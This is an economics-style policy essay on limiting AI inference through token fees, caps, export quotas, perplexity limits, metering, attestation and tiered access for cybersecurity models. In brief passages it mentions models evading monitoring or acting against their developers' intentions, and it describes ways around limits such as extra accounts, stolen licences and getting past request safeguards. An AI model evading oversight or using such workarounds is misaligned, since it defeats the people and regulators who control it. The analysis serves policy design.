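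A permit meant to prevent dangerous use should expire soon or apply to only one model. This is inconvenient for users with uneven workloads, such as a company that checks all its code once a year. A licence could give that company a larger compute allowance for an agreed month.

### What happens when someone exceeds the limit

A fine that is too low turns a cap into a fee. If a permit is worth $36 and the fine for using a unit of compute without one is $30, companies will exceed the cap and pay the fine. Some permit systems set a price ceiling like this on purpose.

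The fine also has to account for undetected violations. Christoph suggests random audits with escalating penalties, which should make following the rules cheaper than breaking them. If auditors catch one violation in five, the fine must be more than 5 × $36 = $180 per unit. The regulator could also subtract the excess from the company's next quota, but this would not undo any harm already done.

Fines are a poor way to enforce a per-task cap because an attacker will not pay them, so the provider needs to stop each run when it reaches the limit. Aguirre suggests building a similar control into chips, which would perform only a licensed amount of inference and then wait for new permission. A regulator could turn a model off by withholding that permission.

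An automatic stop can destroy useful work. If a programmer's agent reaches a 15-million-token cap just before it finishes a repair, most of those tokens may be wasted. Providers would need a quick way to grant extensions, which attackers would also request.

### Quotas and charges on exported chips

American export policy is the closest real-world test of both instruments, though it applies to chips instead of tokens. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China and some other countries were largely excluded. Most other countries received a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, which they could double by signing a security agreement with the United States.

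Orders of up to about 1,700 chips per buyer each year did not count towards the quota. Thirty buyers could together have imported as many chips this way as the quota allowed, much as a person can get around a cap per user by opening more accounts. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so the rule never had a full trial.

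The government then turned to charges. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. In January 2026, a Commerce Department rule also limited shipments of such a chip to China to half the volume sold to American customers. This limit grows with American sales, so, like Bornstein and Bedi's allowances, it does not fix a total.

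The charges do not depend on how buyers use the chips, and they are small per token. If a chip costs $30,000 and produces 100 billion tokens over its life, a 25% charge adds 7.5 cents per million tokens, compared with the $200 fee considered earlier as a deterrent to attackers.

Limits on hardware also encourage people to get more from each chip. Bornstein and Bedi argue that export rules pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of their training and inference costs. They count this as a success, but for a government trying to limit dangerous inference, it means that a quota of chips allows more use every year.

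### Limiting capability instead of use

A government or group of companies could instead limit how capable models become. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes doing this partly with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. After pretraining, a developer shows the model new text and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln p is the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and a lower figure means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

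Developers would agree not to go below a certain figure until they could better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed such limits on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

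A perplexity limit does not account for inference budgets. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news. A model therefore has the same perplexity and training compute whether a user gives it 2 million tokens or 50 million. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

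In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Part of o3's higher score probably comes from the extra tokens it uses on each question as a reasoning model.

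By Kaplan's figures, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Kaplan also expects companies under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions.

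In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a given perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. If closed models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would also rely more on inference compute, which could make them improve faster than the estimate suggests.

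Developers could also make a model's perplexity look worse than its ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party administers it, but they would prefer a proposal that also limited research into better training methods. Otherwise, companies could save up discoveries and use them once the limit rose.

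Kaplan recommends also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, according to 凤凰网科技. Tests of the finished model can capture the effect of inference compute, but only up to the budget testers give it. Leading models' hacking scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, so a model might stay under a capability limit at that budget and exceed it at 100 million. Such a limit would therefore also need a cap on the inference budget.

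Limits on development may increase the supply of inference. In an example by Dean and Larsen, a company cuts the share of its computing power used to improve models from 66% to 20%. The share used to serve customers rises from about 19% to 51%, so the company could sell around 2.7 times as much inference. Prices would probably fall for everyone, including attackers, unless a fee or cap on use restrained demand.

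## Can inference be measured and a limit or fee enforced?

A government could base a fee or cap on the token counts that AI companies already keep for billing. It would then have to make counts from different models comparable, check that companies report them honestly, and deal with inference that no company records.

### What a usage record contains

When a customer's program sends a request to a commercial model, the provider returns a record of the tokens used along with the answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock and found that all four do this.

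The records separate several kinds of token. Input tokens are the text the model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes. Reasoning tokens are text the model writes while working towards its answer, and the customer may see only a summary of them. Cached tokens are input that the provider has recently processed, so it can reuse the saved result instead of repeating the computation.

Token totals are misleading unless everyone counts cached tokens the same way. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to a model, and each call adds 5,000 tokens that the model must reread in every later call. The model reads 500,000 tokens of new text but about 25 million tokens in all. A cap of 15 million tokens would stop this run if it counted every token read, but not if it counted only new text.

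OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input total. Customers can also see them separately by project, user or model, according to OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs*. McFadyen and colleagues counted everything the models read or wrote in their hacking tests, so a cap based on those results would have to do the same.

### Why tokens are not equal units

Models divide text into tokens differently. Irwin and colleagues point out that the same sentence has different token counts in different models and languages, so a flat fee per token would charge some people more for the same content. They would set a separate rate for each family of models.

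Computation per token varies much more. The arithmetic behind Bornstein and Bedi's estimate implies that a model with 5 billion parameters needs about a hundredth as much computation per token as one with 500 billion.

The danger per token also varies, since newer models can complete much longer hacking tasks with the same token budget. A regulator could weight each model's tokens by risk, as Christoph's permits do for training runs, but it would need to verify both which model a company ran and how many tokens it used.

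### Twenty mechanisms, fifteen of them in use

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed twenty mechanisms for monitoring inference, verifying reports about it or enforcing rules. The review, published in September 2026, compares research papers with the four services' documentation as of May. It rates each mechanism on a four-point scale:

1. "Currently deployable" means that a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially.
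2. "Near-term" means that the technology exists but needs two to three years of further work.
3. "Requires R&D" means that important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
4. "Speculative" means that the mechanism exists only as an idea.

Ansari rated fifteen mechanisms as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as requiring R&D and one as speculative, and chose the more pessimistic rating where sources disagreed.

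Companies built most of the fifteen mechanisms to bill customers, prevent abuse and share out capacity, and a regulator could not simply rely on them. Ansari therefore also rated how well each would work against twelve kinds of adversary. The table gives the ratings for two of these, a moderately capable user and a state that runs models on its own servers.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Against a moderately capable user | Against a state running its own models |
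|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Currently deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Account identity and request tracing | Currently deployable | Partial | Inadequate |
| Licensing and access control | Currently deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Rate limits | Currently deployable | Partial | Partial |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Near-term | Not applicable | Partial |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D | Not applicable | Inadequate |
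| Energy monitoring per request | Speculative | Inadequate | Inadequate |

None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against such a state, and only three are partly effective. Ansari includes rate limits among the three because the state would still need commercial platforms to operate at large scale. This assessment seems too favorable, since a state with enough chips would not need those platforms.

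Existing rate limits show that providers can count tokens and stop requests as they happen, but the limits are far too high to restrain a dangerous task. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute. A customer using the full allowance would use about 1.3 billion tokens a month, 13 times the example monthly cap given earlier.

The ratings are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater assessed the readiness of seven mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Changing one rating would have moved the 0.74 by about 0.13.

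Nobody independently checked the adversary ratings, and some look odd. Token accounting is rated "inadequate" against the least capable companies that might run a model dishonestly but "partial" against more capable ones. The broad finding is more convincing than the individual ratings because it follows from the fact that a provider's meter cannot count what happens on someone else's servers.

### Checking what companies report

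Irwin and colleagues note that a company that charges by the token and also pays a token tax gains by overstating use to customers and understating it to the tax office. Auditors could compare the two sets of figures and check them against the records of the cloud company that runs the model. The check against cloud records is weaker when the same company owns both the model and the cloud, as Google does.

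Attestation would give auditors better evidence. A chip runs the model in a sealed-off area and signs a statement of which code and model it used. An auditor can check the signature without reading the customer's text. Google and Nvidia already offer this kind of hardware, but none of the four services in Ansari's review makes it available for ordinary model requests. Attestation can prove what one machine ran, but it cannot detect another machine that signs nothing.

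A meter built into every chip would cover more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of hardware controls, describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks per chip, each using fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. But no working prototype exists. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years and the chips would take another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

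Current Nvidia chips already count operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults and would not withstand deliberate tampering. Power meters can show that a data center is busy but not what it is computing. They might expose a company that reported only a tenth of its true use, but probably not one that left out 5%.

### What each instrument needs to know

| Instrument | Evidence it needs | Result if some evidence is missing |
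|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Each provider's total use | The provider pays too little |
| User cap | All use by one person or company, across accounts and providers | Some users can exceed the cap by a large margin |
| Total cap | The use supplied by every provider | Actual use exceeds the cap |

Small errors in reported use do the least damage under a flat fee. In the market from the earlier examples, a provider that hid 5% of its use would in effect pay $34.20 per unit instead of $36, and use would rise from 64 units to about 66. With a cap of 64 units, the same underreporting would allow use of about 67. Auditors who discovered the error a year later could collect the unpaid fee with interest, but they could not undo harm from use above the cap.

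A user cap depends much more on identity than a flat fee or a total cap does, because each extra account brings another allowance. Extra accounts make no difference to the other two. Providers can try to link accounts to one customer, but Ansari's hardware review notes that each provider's identity checks and billing records cover only its own accounts. A user cap across the whole market would need a shared identity system.

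Open-weight models weaken all three instruments only when people run them privately. Companies that sell access to these models by the token keep the same kind of records as other providers, but when a company runs one on its own chips, no outsider has a record of it.

Foreign providers keep records, but a government may have no power to demand them. Ansari points out that a user in one country may send a request to a company based in a second, which processes it in a third on chips from a fourth. Providers' location records show where a request entered the system and where the provider routed it, but not which chips processed it. To tax local customers, a government needs to know only where the customers are, but to enforce a cap on a country's data centers it must know where the computation happened.

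### When companies break the rules

Incomplete enforcement can also change whether a fee or a cap works better. *Prices vs. quantities with incomplete enforcement* (Montero, 1999) extends Weitzman's analysis to rules that some companies break. A fee and a cap designed for incomplete enforcement work equally well if the regulator knows the cost and benefit curves. Uncertainty about the curves gives the cap an advantage, and the cap is then always better when the two slopes are equal.

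This is probably because companies break a cap most often when demand is high, which makes the cap somewhat flexible, like a fee. For example, companies under a cap of 64 units might expect to pay $40 in fines for each unit above it. When demand is $10 higher than expected, the next unit is worth $46 to them, so they exceed the cap until the value falls to $40, at 70 units. The best level under the gentle harm curve is 72, so the weakly enforced cap does better than a strict one, which would hold use at 64.

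This helps only if the extra use is mostly harmless and the companies respond to fines. Making a cap easy to break does not help if the cap is meant to stop a single attack.

### How leakage changes the harm avoided

Leakage happens when a rule drives users to suppliers it does not cover. Ansari gives no leakage rate, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose each unit of ten million tokens does $36 of harm and people would use 100 units without a rule. If nobody can switch to an uncovered supplier, a fee of $36 per unit or a cap of 64 units would cut use by 36 units and avoid 36 × $36 = $1,296 of harm.

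Suppose half the users, spread evenly across the market, can switch to an uncovered supplier for an extra $20 per unit. All of them switch, since $20 is less than the $36 fee. They use 40 units there, while the other half pay the fee and use 32.

Under the cap, permits go to the highest bidders, but their price cannot rise above $20 because users would start switching to providers the cap doesn't cover. Covered providers supply all 64 permitted units, and users buy another 16 from uncovered providers.

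| Rule | Covered use | Use elsewhere | Harm avoided if a unit elsewhere does $36 of harm | Harm avoided if it does $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $36 fee | 32 | 40 | $1,008 | $448 |
| Cap of 64 units | 64 | 16 | $720 | $496 |

The fee reduces total use more, because users who cannot switch still face the full $36. But it shifts more use to suppliers outside the rule. The cap prevents more harm than the fee if each unit used elsewhere causes more than $48 of damage.

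Inference elsewhere could be either more harmful or less harmful. An open-weight model may have no working safeguards, but it may also be months behind the best closed models at hacking, so an attacker may accomplish less with each token.

A stricter rule does not necessarily help. Lowering the cap from 64 units to 40 would leave total use at 80 units and move 24 more of them elsewhere. If uncovered use does $50 of harm per unit, a fee just below $20 would be safer than either rule in the table. Nobody would switch, and the fee would avoid about $720 of harm.

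The result also depends on which users leave. If the half who can switch caused all the harm, and caused the same amount per unit with any provider, both rules would avoid $720 of harm, because that group uses 40 units under either rule. People planning attacks have the strongest reason to avoid a provider that keeps records, so leakage may reduce the harm avoided by a larger share than the share of tokens that move.

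### The cost to privacy

A flat fee needs the least personal information, because a provider can report one total for all its customers. A cap on each user's total use across providers would need a central record of how much AI each person or company uses. Even if the record left out the text of prompts and responses, someone with access to it could infer that a law firm had suddenly become very busy or that a newspaper was working through a large set of documents.

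Rules that depend on the purpose of use require more intrusive monitoring, since someone may have to read the requests. Ansari likens this monitoring to surveillance of communications rather than financial reporting, and considers it unsettled whether existing privacy laws would allow it.

Providers already keep some of this material. OpenAI stores logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, though approved customers can opt out. Google's standard period is 90 days, but it keeps prompts and replies for 60 days for certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

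A regulator could enforce a cap without seeing any of that text. The provider could keep monthly token counts and delete the text on its usual schedule. Ansari's hardware review describes a similar proposal by Egan and Heim, in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at data or code. Attestation could also confirm a count without exposing the text, but no legal framework yet requires companies to provide it in that form.

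### When countries choose separately

Some countries may choose fees and others limits, and the harm from inference can cross borders. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Mideksa and Weitzman, 2019) studies governments that each choose between a fee and a limit in their own interest while pollution affects them all. If the uncertainties in different countries are independent, each government's best choice follows Weitzman's original formula, applied to the slopes of its own marginal costs and benefits.

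That choice can still be bad for the group. Mideksa (2019), in *Prices vs. Quantities with Multiple Countries*, shows that a country with a fee gets the benefit of flexible use but passes part of the risk to its neighbours. In terms of harm, let d be how fast one country's marginal harm rises with total use in all countries. For that country, a fee's advantage is s²(b − d)/(2b²), as before. For n similar countries together, the advantage of one country's fee is

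s²(b − nd)/(2b²)

because the swings in its use affect all of them.

If two countries have b = 1, s² = 100 and d = 0.6, each gains 100 × (1 − 0.6)/2 = $20 by choosing a fee over a cap, but makes the other lose $30. If both choose fees, each is $10 worse off than if both had chosen caps. In Mideksa's own two-country example, quotas that each country sets selfishly produce more than twice the joint benefit of the best possible taxes.

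Countries probably share most shocks to demand for inference, as users do. If the shocks in the same example are shared, a fee is still worth $20 to a country whose neighbour has a cap, but it costs $40 if the neighbour has a fee, because use then surges in both countries at once. Two identical countries could therefore settle on different instruments, as Mideksa also finds.

A union of countries takes into account the risk that its members impose on one another, so it is more likely than a single country to choose a quantity limit. Mideksa sees this pattern in climate policy, where the EU has a carbon market while individual countries often use carbon taxes.

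*Prices vs. Quantities with incomplete enforcement and different enforcement probabilities* (Rohling, 2010) starts from the common argument that countries find it harder to enforce price rules on one another than quantity rules. Under an international agreement on inference fees, for example, a government could charge the agreed fee and return the money to data centers by subsidizing their electricity.

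A quantity limit is easier to check only if other countries can see how much inference is run. Ansari considers attestation one of the main tools for an international agreement but only a supporting tool for a single national regulator, because several countries could set up a shared authority to verify the signatures. International rules against money laundering show that such cooperation is possible, though the rules, which now cover more than 200 jurisdictions, took about thirty years to build.

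## Can tiered access combine fees and caps better than either alone?

A regulator that can meter inference can limit how far the price of permits moves, charge more per token as use grows, or set different rules for different groups of users, instead of relying on a single fee or a single cap. AI companies already group their customers, though mostly by what the model will help them with rather than by how many tokens they use.

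### Permits with a floor and a ceiling

In 1976 the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a permit market with limits on the price. The regulator issues a fixed number of permits. If their price rises to a ceiling, it sells more at that price, and if the price falls to a floor, it buys permits back. This scheme is an ordinary cap if the ceiling is very high and the floor is zero, and a fee if the floor and ceiling are the same. Weitzman notes that the best mixture therefore cannot do worse than either a cap or a fee alone.

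In the invented market with the steep harm curve, marginal harm is 20 + 4Q dollars and the best cap is 16 units. A regulator could issue 16 permits with a price floor of $76 and a ceiling of $92. If demand is $10 higher than expected, 16 permits would trade at $94, so the regulator sells two more at $92 and use rises to 18 units. If demand is $10 lower than expected, the price would fall to $74, so the regulator buys two permits back at $76 and use falls to 14 units. In each case, this is the best level of use for that demand. The table shows the average net benefit for both curves, using a floor of $34 and a ceiling of $38 for the gentle one.

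| Marginal harm | Fee | Cap | Permits with floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 0.25Q | $2,597.50 | $2,560 | $2,600 |
| 20 + 4Q | $490 | $640 | $650 |

The floor and ceiling work because they make permits more expensive as use grows, roughly in line with marginal harm. The match is exact here only because demand takes two values. If demand were $5 higher than expected, the price would be $89, below the ceiling, and use would stay at 16 units when 17 would be best.

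Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, simulated this kind of rule for greenhouse gases. The best tax produced gains of $337 billion worldwide, compared with $69 billion for the best permit system. Permits with a price ceiling, which Pizer calls a "trigger" price, did only slightly better than the tax, as in the gentle case above. The ceiling helped more when the cap was badly chosen. Holding emissions at their 1990 level did much better with a trigger price of $100 per tonne of carbon than without one.

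A ceiling can also allow too much use. If demand in the steep case were $20 higher than expected, the regulator would sell 12 extra permits at $92. Use would reach 28 units, and net benefit would be $840, less than the $960 under a plain cap of 16. *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (Murray, Newell and Pizer, 2008) proposes an allowance reserve, which limits the number of extra permits. With a reserve of four, use would stop at 20 units, the best level, and net benefit would be $1,000. A regulator worried about sudden jumps in what models can do would want a small reserve.

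### Charges that rise with use

Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that Weitzman's comparison puts the fee at a disadvantage by allowing only one rate, even when each additional unit does more harm than the last. If a single company causes all the harm, the government can charge it the marginal harm of each unit. Under the steep curve, the fee would be $60 for the tenth unit and $92 for the eighteenth. The company would stop at 18 units when demand is high and at 14 when it is low. To set these fees, the government needs to know only the harm curve, but to find the best single fee or cap it would also have to forecast demand.

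If the harm is uncertain, the government charges the expected harm. This is no longer perfect, but it is still better than a cap, which Kaplow and Shavell treat as an extreme fee schedule that charges nothing up to the limit and an unpayable amount beyond it. The result assumes that harm and demand are unrelated. If they are correlated, the best schedule changes, but a well-designed one is still better than a cap. Kaplow and Shavell think such a correlation is unusual for pollution, but it is likely for inference because better models can increase both harm and demand.

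A rising fee schedule is harder to apply when many users cause the harm together. Suppose 100 identical customers make up the market, and each pays 20 + 4q dollars for its own qth unit. Nobody buys enough to reach the expensive units, so each pays only about $23 for its last unit and total use is 77 units instead of 16. The regulator could make each customer's schedule 100 times steeper, but then a customer using 0.3 units would pay $140 per unit for any more and one using 0.1 would pay $60, though both would add the same harm. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, study this trade-off and find that the schedule should be steeper when total demand is harder to predict and flatter when the regulator can see large differences between companies.

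Kaplow and Shavell suggest charging everyone one rate and resetting it each period to the marginal harm at the latest total. They expect the rate to settle quickly, and with the gentle curve it does. When demand is high, the fee goes from $36 to $38.50, then $37.88, and closes in on $38. With the steep curve, the fee fails to settle. A fee of $84 leads to 26 units of use, where marginal harm is $124. A $124 fee stops all use, which drops marginal harm to $20, and a $20 fee brings use up to 90 units. To prevent these swings, the regulator would have to move the fee only a fifth of the way toward marginal harm each time. That takes it straight from $84 to $92, but choosing the fraction requires knowing how users respond to price.

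Another of their designs works without any forecast of demand. The regulator issues numbered permits, each with its own usage fee, and the fees follow the harm curve. Permit 10 costs $60 to use and permit 18 costs $92. Companies trade the permits. When demand is high, permit 10 sells for $32 and permit 18 sells for nothing, so every company pays a total of $92 per unit and use stops at 18 units.

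A fee schedule based on harm can work even when marginal harm falls as the budget for a task grows. In the earlier hacking example, a run of 50 million tokens is worth $500 to the user and has a 30% chance of doing damage. If the damage is $1,000, the user pays the expected harm of $300 and goes ahead. If it is $2,000, the charge is $600 and the user gives up. Both choices are right, because the run goes ahead only when it is worth more than the harm expected from it. But the rate would be highest for small tasks, at $25 per million for the first 2 million tokens and about $1.55 per million for the last, and harmless users would pay the same as dangerous ones.

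### Different rules for different groups

Structured access lets a provider charge users according to the harm they do, instead of charging everyone for the average user's harm. Suppose one user does $1 of harm per million tokens and another does $9. Each values the next million tokens at 20 − q dollars beyond their cost, where q is the number of millions already used. If both pay the average, $5 per million tokens, each stops at 15 million, and their combined net benefit after subtracting harm is $225. With separate fees of $1 and $9, they stop at 19 million and 11 million, and the net benefit rises to $241.

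The gain from separate fees grows with the square of the difference in harm between users. It is $16 per pair of users when one does $1 of harm and the other $9, and would be $25 if the harms were $0 and $10. Sorting mistakes reduce the gain quickly. If two equally large groups had harms of $1 and $9 and 10% of each were put in the wrong group, the average harm in the two groups would be $1.80 and $8.20, and the gain would fall from $16 to about $10 per pair.

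Tiered access also allows different instruments for different groups. A fee suits users whose harm per token is small and steady, while a per-task cap suits users the provider knows nothing about, if the danger is a long attack. Kang's worst-case argument for a ceiling assumes a regulator that knows only average harm, so it is somewhat weaker for a group whose members the provider has checked.

### What AI companies do now

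On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so Anthropic separates customers by permission rather than price.

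When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that its safeguards would send requests on some sensitive topics to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. They seem to reduce performance only slightly in ordinary science. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scores 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable scores 74.6%, a gap the company attributes to tasks where the safeguards took effect.

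Security teams apply for access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. They must give details of the organisation and the applicant, describe their security work, and state that they have the required security controls. The levels of access include Defense and Red Team (a red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Anthropic says members must let it store their data so that it can look for misuse, although some customers who already have an exemption can keep that exemption. For customers who build their own software on the model, approval covers only the workspaces they assign it to, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*.

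OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started out broader than access to Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, while OpenAI was adding levels to its scheme that unlocked more powerful abilities for users who passed stricter identity checks. The highest level gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Verified users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and the scheme aims to prevent them from stealing data, making malware or testing systems without permission. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to teams that defend open-source software and critical infrastructure. These credits are a negative fee for users whose work benefits others.

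### Limits that money can lift

Most token limits have nothing to do with safety. A simple test is whether a customer can pay to remove the limit, since a well-funded attacker can pay too.

| Limit | What removes it | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per minute | A higher paid tier | Capacity |
| Subscribers' use of Fable 5 at no extra charge, until 22 June 2026 | Usage credits | Revenue and capacity |
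| Normal speed of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Twice the price, for up to 2.5 times the speed | Revenue and capacity |
| Safeguards on cybersecurity and biology requests | Passing a verification programme | Safety |
| 30-day data storage for Mythos | An exemption, or monitoring on the customer's own systems | Safety |

The subscription terms come from Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. None of the safety limits in the table restricts how many tokens a permitted task may use.

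Commercial limits can still reduce harm while chips are scarce, but companies have a strong incentive to relax them later. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the charge for text the model has already processed by 75%, which makes long-running agents cheaper, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In the earlier example, about 98% of the 25 million tokens the agent reads are text of this kind. The price cut therefore favours the long runs that a cap per task would restrict.

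### A three-tier design

The following design combines a fee, a cap and a licence. All its numbers are invented except the 30 million tokens, which were once the fewest needed for a successful run of The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. Inference costs $1 per million tokens to supply, and unlicensed customers do an average of 20 cents of expected harm per million.

| Band | Tokens a month | Longest task | Fee per million | Conditions |
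|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of fee | First 20 million | 15 million | None | Ordinary account |
| Charged | 20 million to 5 billion | 15 million | $0.20 | Verified company or person |
| Licensed | Quota set in the licence | Set in the licence | None | $3,000 yearly review, stored logs, no resale |

A student uses 8 million tokens a month for coursework, and no task takes more than 2 million. The student pays $8 for the inference and no fee. In the month before a thesis is due, use rises to 25 million tokens, and the fee on the last 5 million is $1.

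A software firm uses 2 billion tokens a month, mostly in programming jobs of about 5 million. It pays $2,000 for the inference and a $396 fee, or about 20%. With a demand elasticity of 1.1, the earlier formula implies that users and providers lose around $44 because some work no longer happens. If the firm does no harm, no benefit offsets that loss.

The firm also wants to rewrite an old program in a new language, which will take one run of 40 million tokens. It asks for a single extension and proves that it controls the code by adding a line the provider chose. The check might take an hour if someone is on duty, or a weekend if not.

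A security team wants to run 100 simulated attacks a month on its clients' networks, using 100 million tokens for each. It applies for a licence, names the networks, and shows that their owners have agreed. The provider gives it 10 billion tokens a month, which expire if unused, and reviews a sample of the logs. The team pays $10,000 for the inference and the equivalent of $250 for the review. It would have paid $2 million under the $200 fee considered earlier as a deterrent to attackers.

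Users partly sort themselves under this design. The software firm pays $4,752 a year in fees, so it would save money by applying for a licence, but the student never would. As harmless firms leave the charged band, the average harm per token among those who stay rises. If half the tokens move out and those tokens were harmless, the average rises from 20 to 40 cents per million, and the fee should double. Firms with something to hide would then pay more than firms willing to be reviewed.

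An attacker gains little from opening extra accounts to avoid the fee, because each free allowance saves only $4 a month. Extra accounts are more useful for getting round the quantity limits. A stolen licence would be far more valuable, since its 10 billion tokens would be enough for 200 attack runs of 50 million tokens each, so the licence should work only for the named team and networks.

The tiered scheme is weakest against short attacks. On the curve fitted to AISI's illustration, an attacker whose attempts use about 3 million tokens each succeeds once for every 37 million tokens. An account that used the whole charged band could break into about 135 targets and pay less than $1,000 in fees. Neither the fee nor the task limit would stop this, so the two lower bands would also need safeguards based on the kind of request, as Fable has. The task limit would then be a backup for when someone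 gets past those safeguards.

### The cost to defenders and researchers

Every check that stops an attacker also delays or turns away some people doing useful work. Suppose 1,000 teams apply for a licence and one of them is an attacker. The review catches attackers 90% of the time but wrongly rejects 5% of honest teams, and each wrongful rejection costs $10,000 in lost work. Those rejections cost about $500,000 in total, so the review is worthwhile only if an attacker with a licence would do more than about $555,000 of damage. A ransomware group could plausibly do that much, given the sums victims pay, but a petty fraudster is much less likely to. A licence therefore makes sense for the most dangerous abilities but not for ordinary use.

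Independent researchers can apply to Anthropic's programme as individuals, but only for Defense access, so those who study attacks cannot get the Red Team level. This is probably because a company has more to lose from misuse and is easier to trace. But the restriction also excludes people who find serious weaknesses in their spare time. A provider could offer them large budgets on its own test networks, where a successful attack would harm nobody.

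Storing data also creates a risk for defenders, since records of their work may describe weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet. Forrester observes that safety monitoring and potential government visibility are now closely linked. Anthropic is introducing a system that checks prompts and responses while they stay on the customer's infrastructure, which would remove much of the objection to storing data.

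Verification also works differently for inference than for training. Ansari points out that cloud companies can check the few large customers who rent chips for long training runs, but inference arrives as huge numbers of small requests, often from programs. A provider can realistically check an account once and then monitor its activity, so if an approved customer passes access to someone else, that person hasn't been verified.

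Access that depends on one decision can also disappear suddenly. In 2026, US export controls made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations once the government approved. Defenders who had built their work around the model had to wait or use a weaker one.

### When the seller is also the judge

The company that decides which customers to trust earns more when it approves a large one, which pushes it towards leniency. Axios described the Fable 5.1 release as a possible new playbook, in which companies must address customers' concerns as well as improve the model. Those concerns might be about safeguards that wrongly block harmless work. Fixing those safeguards would be an improvement, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change has made a safeguard better or weaker.

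A company may also have reasons to be too strict about access. Anthropic's own security product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic could gain by refusing the model to rival security firms that might want it for competing services. It could also gain by refusing researchers who might embarrass it. There is no evidence here that Anthropic has done either, and it charges the same price for both models, which at least removes the temptation to profit directly from the restricted one.

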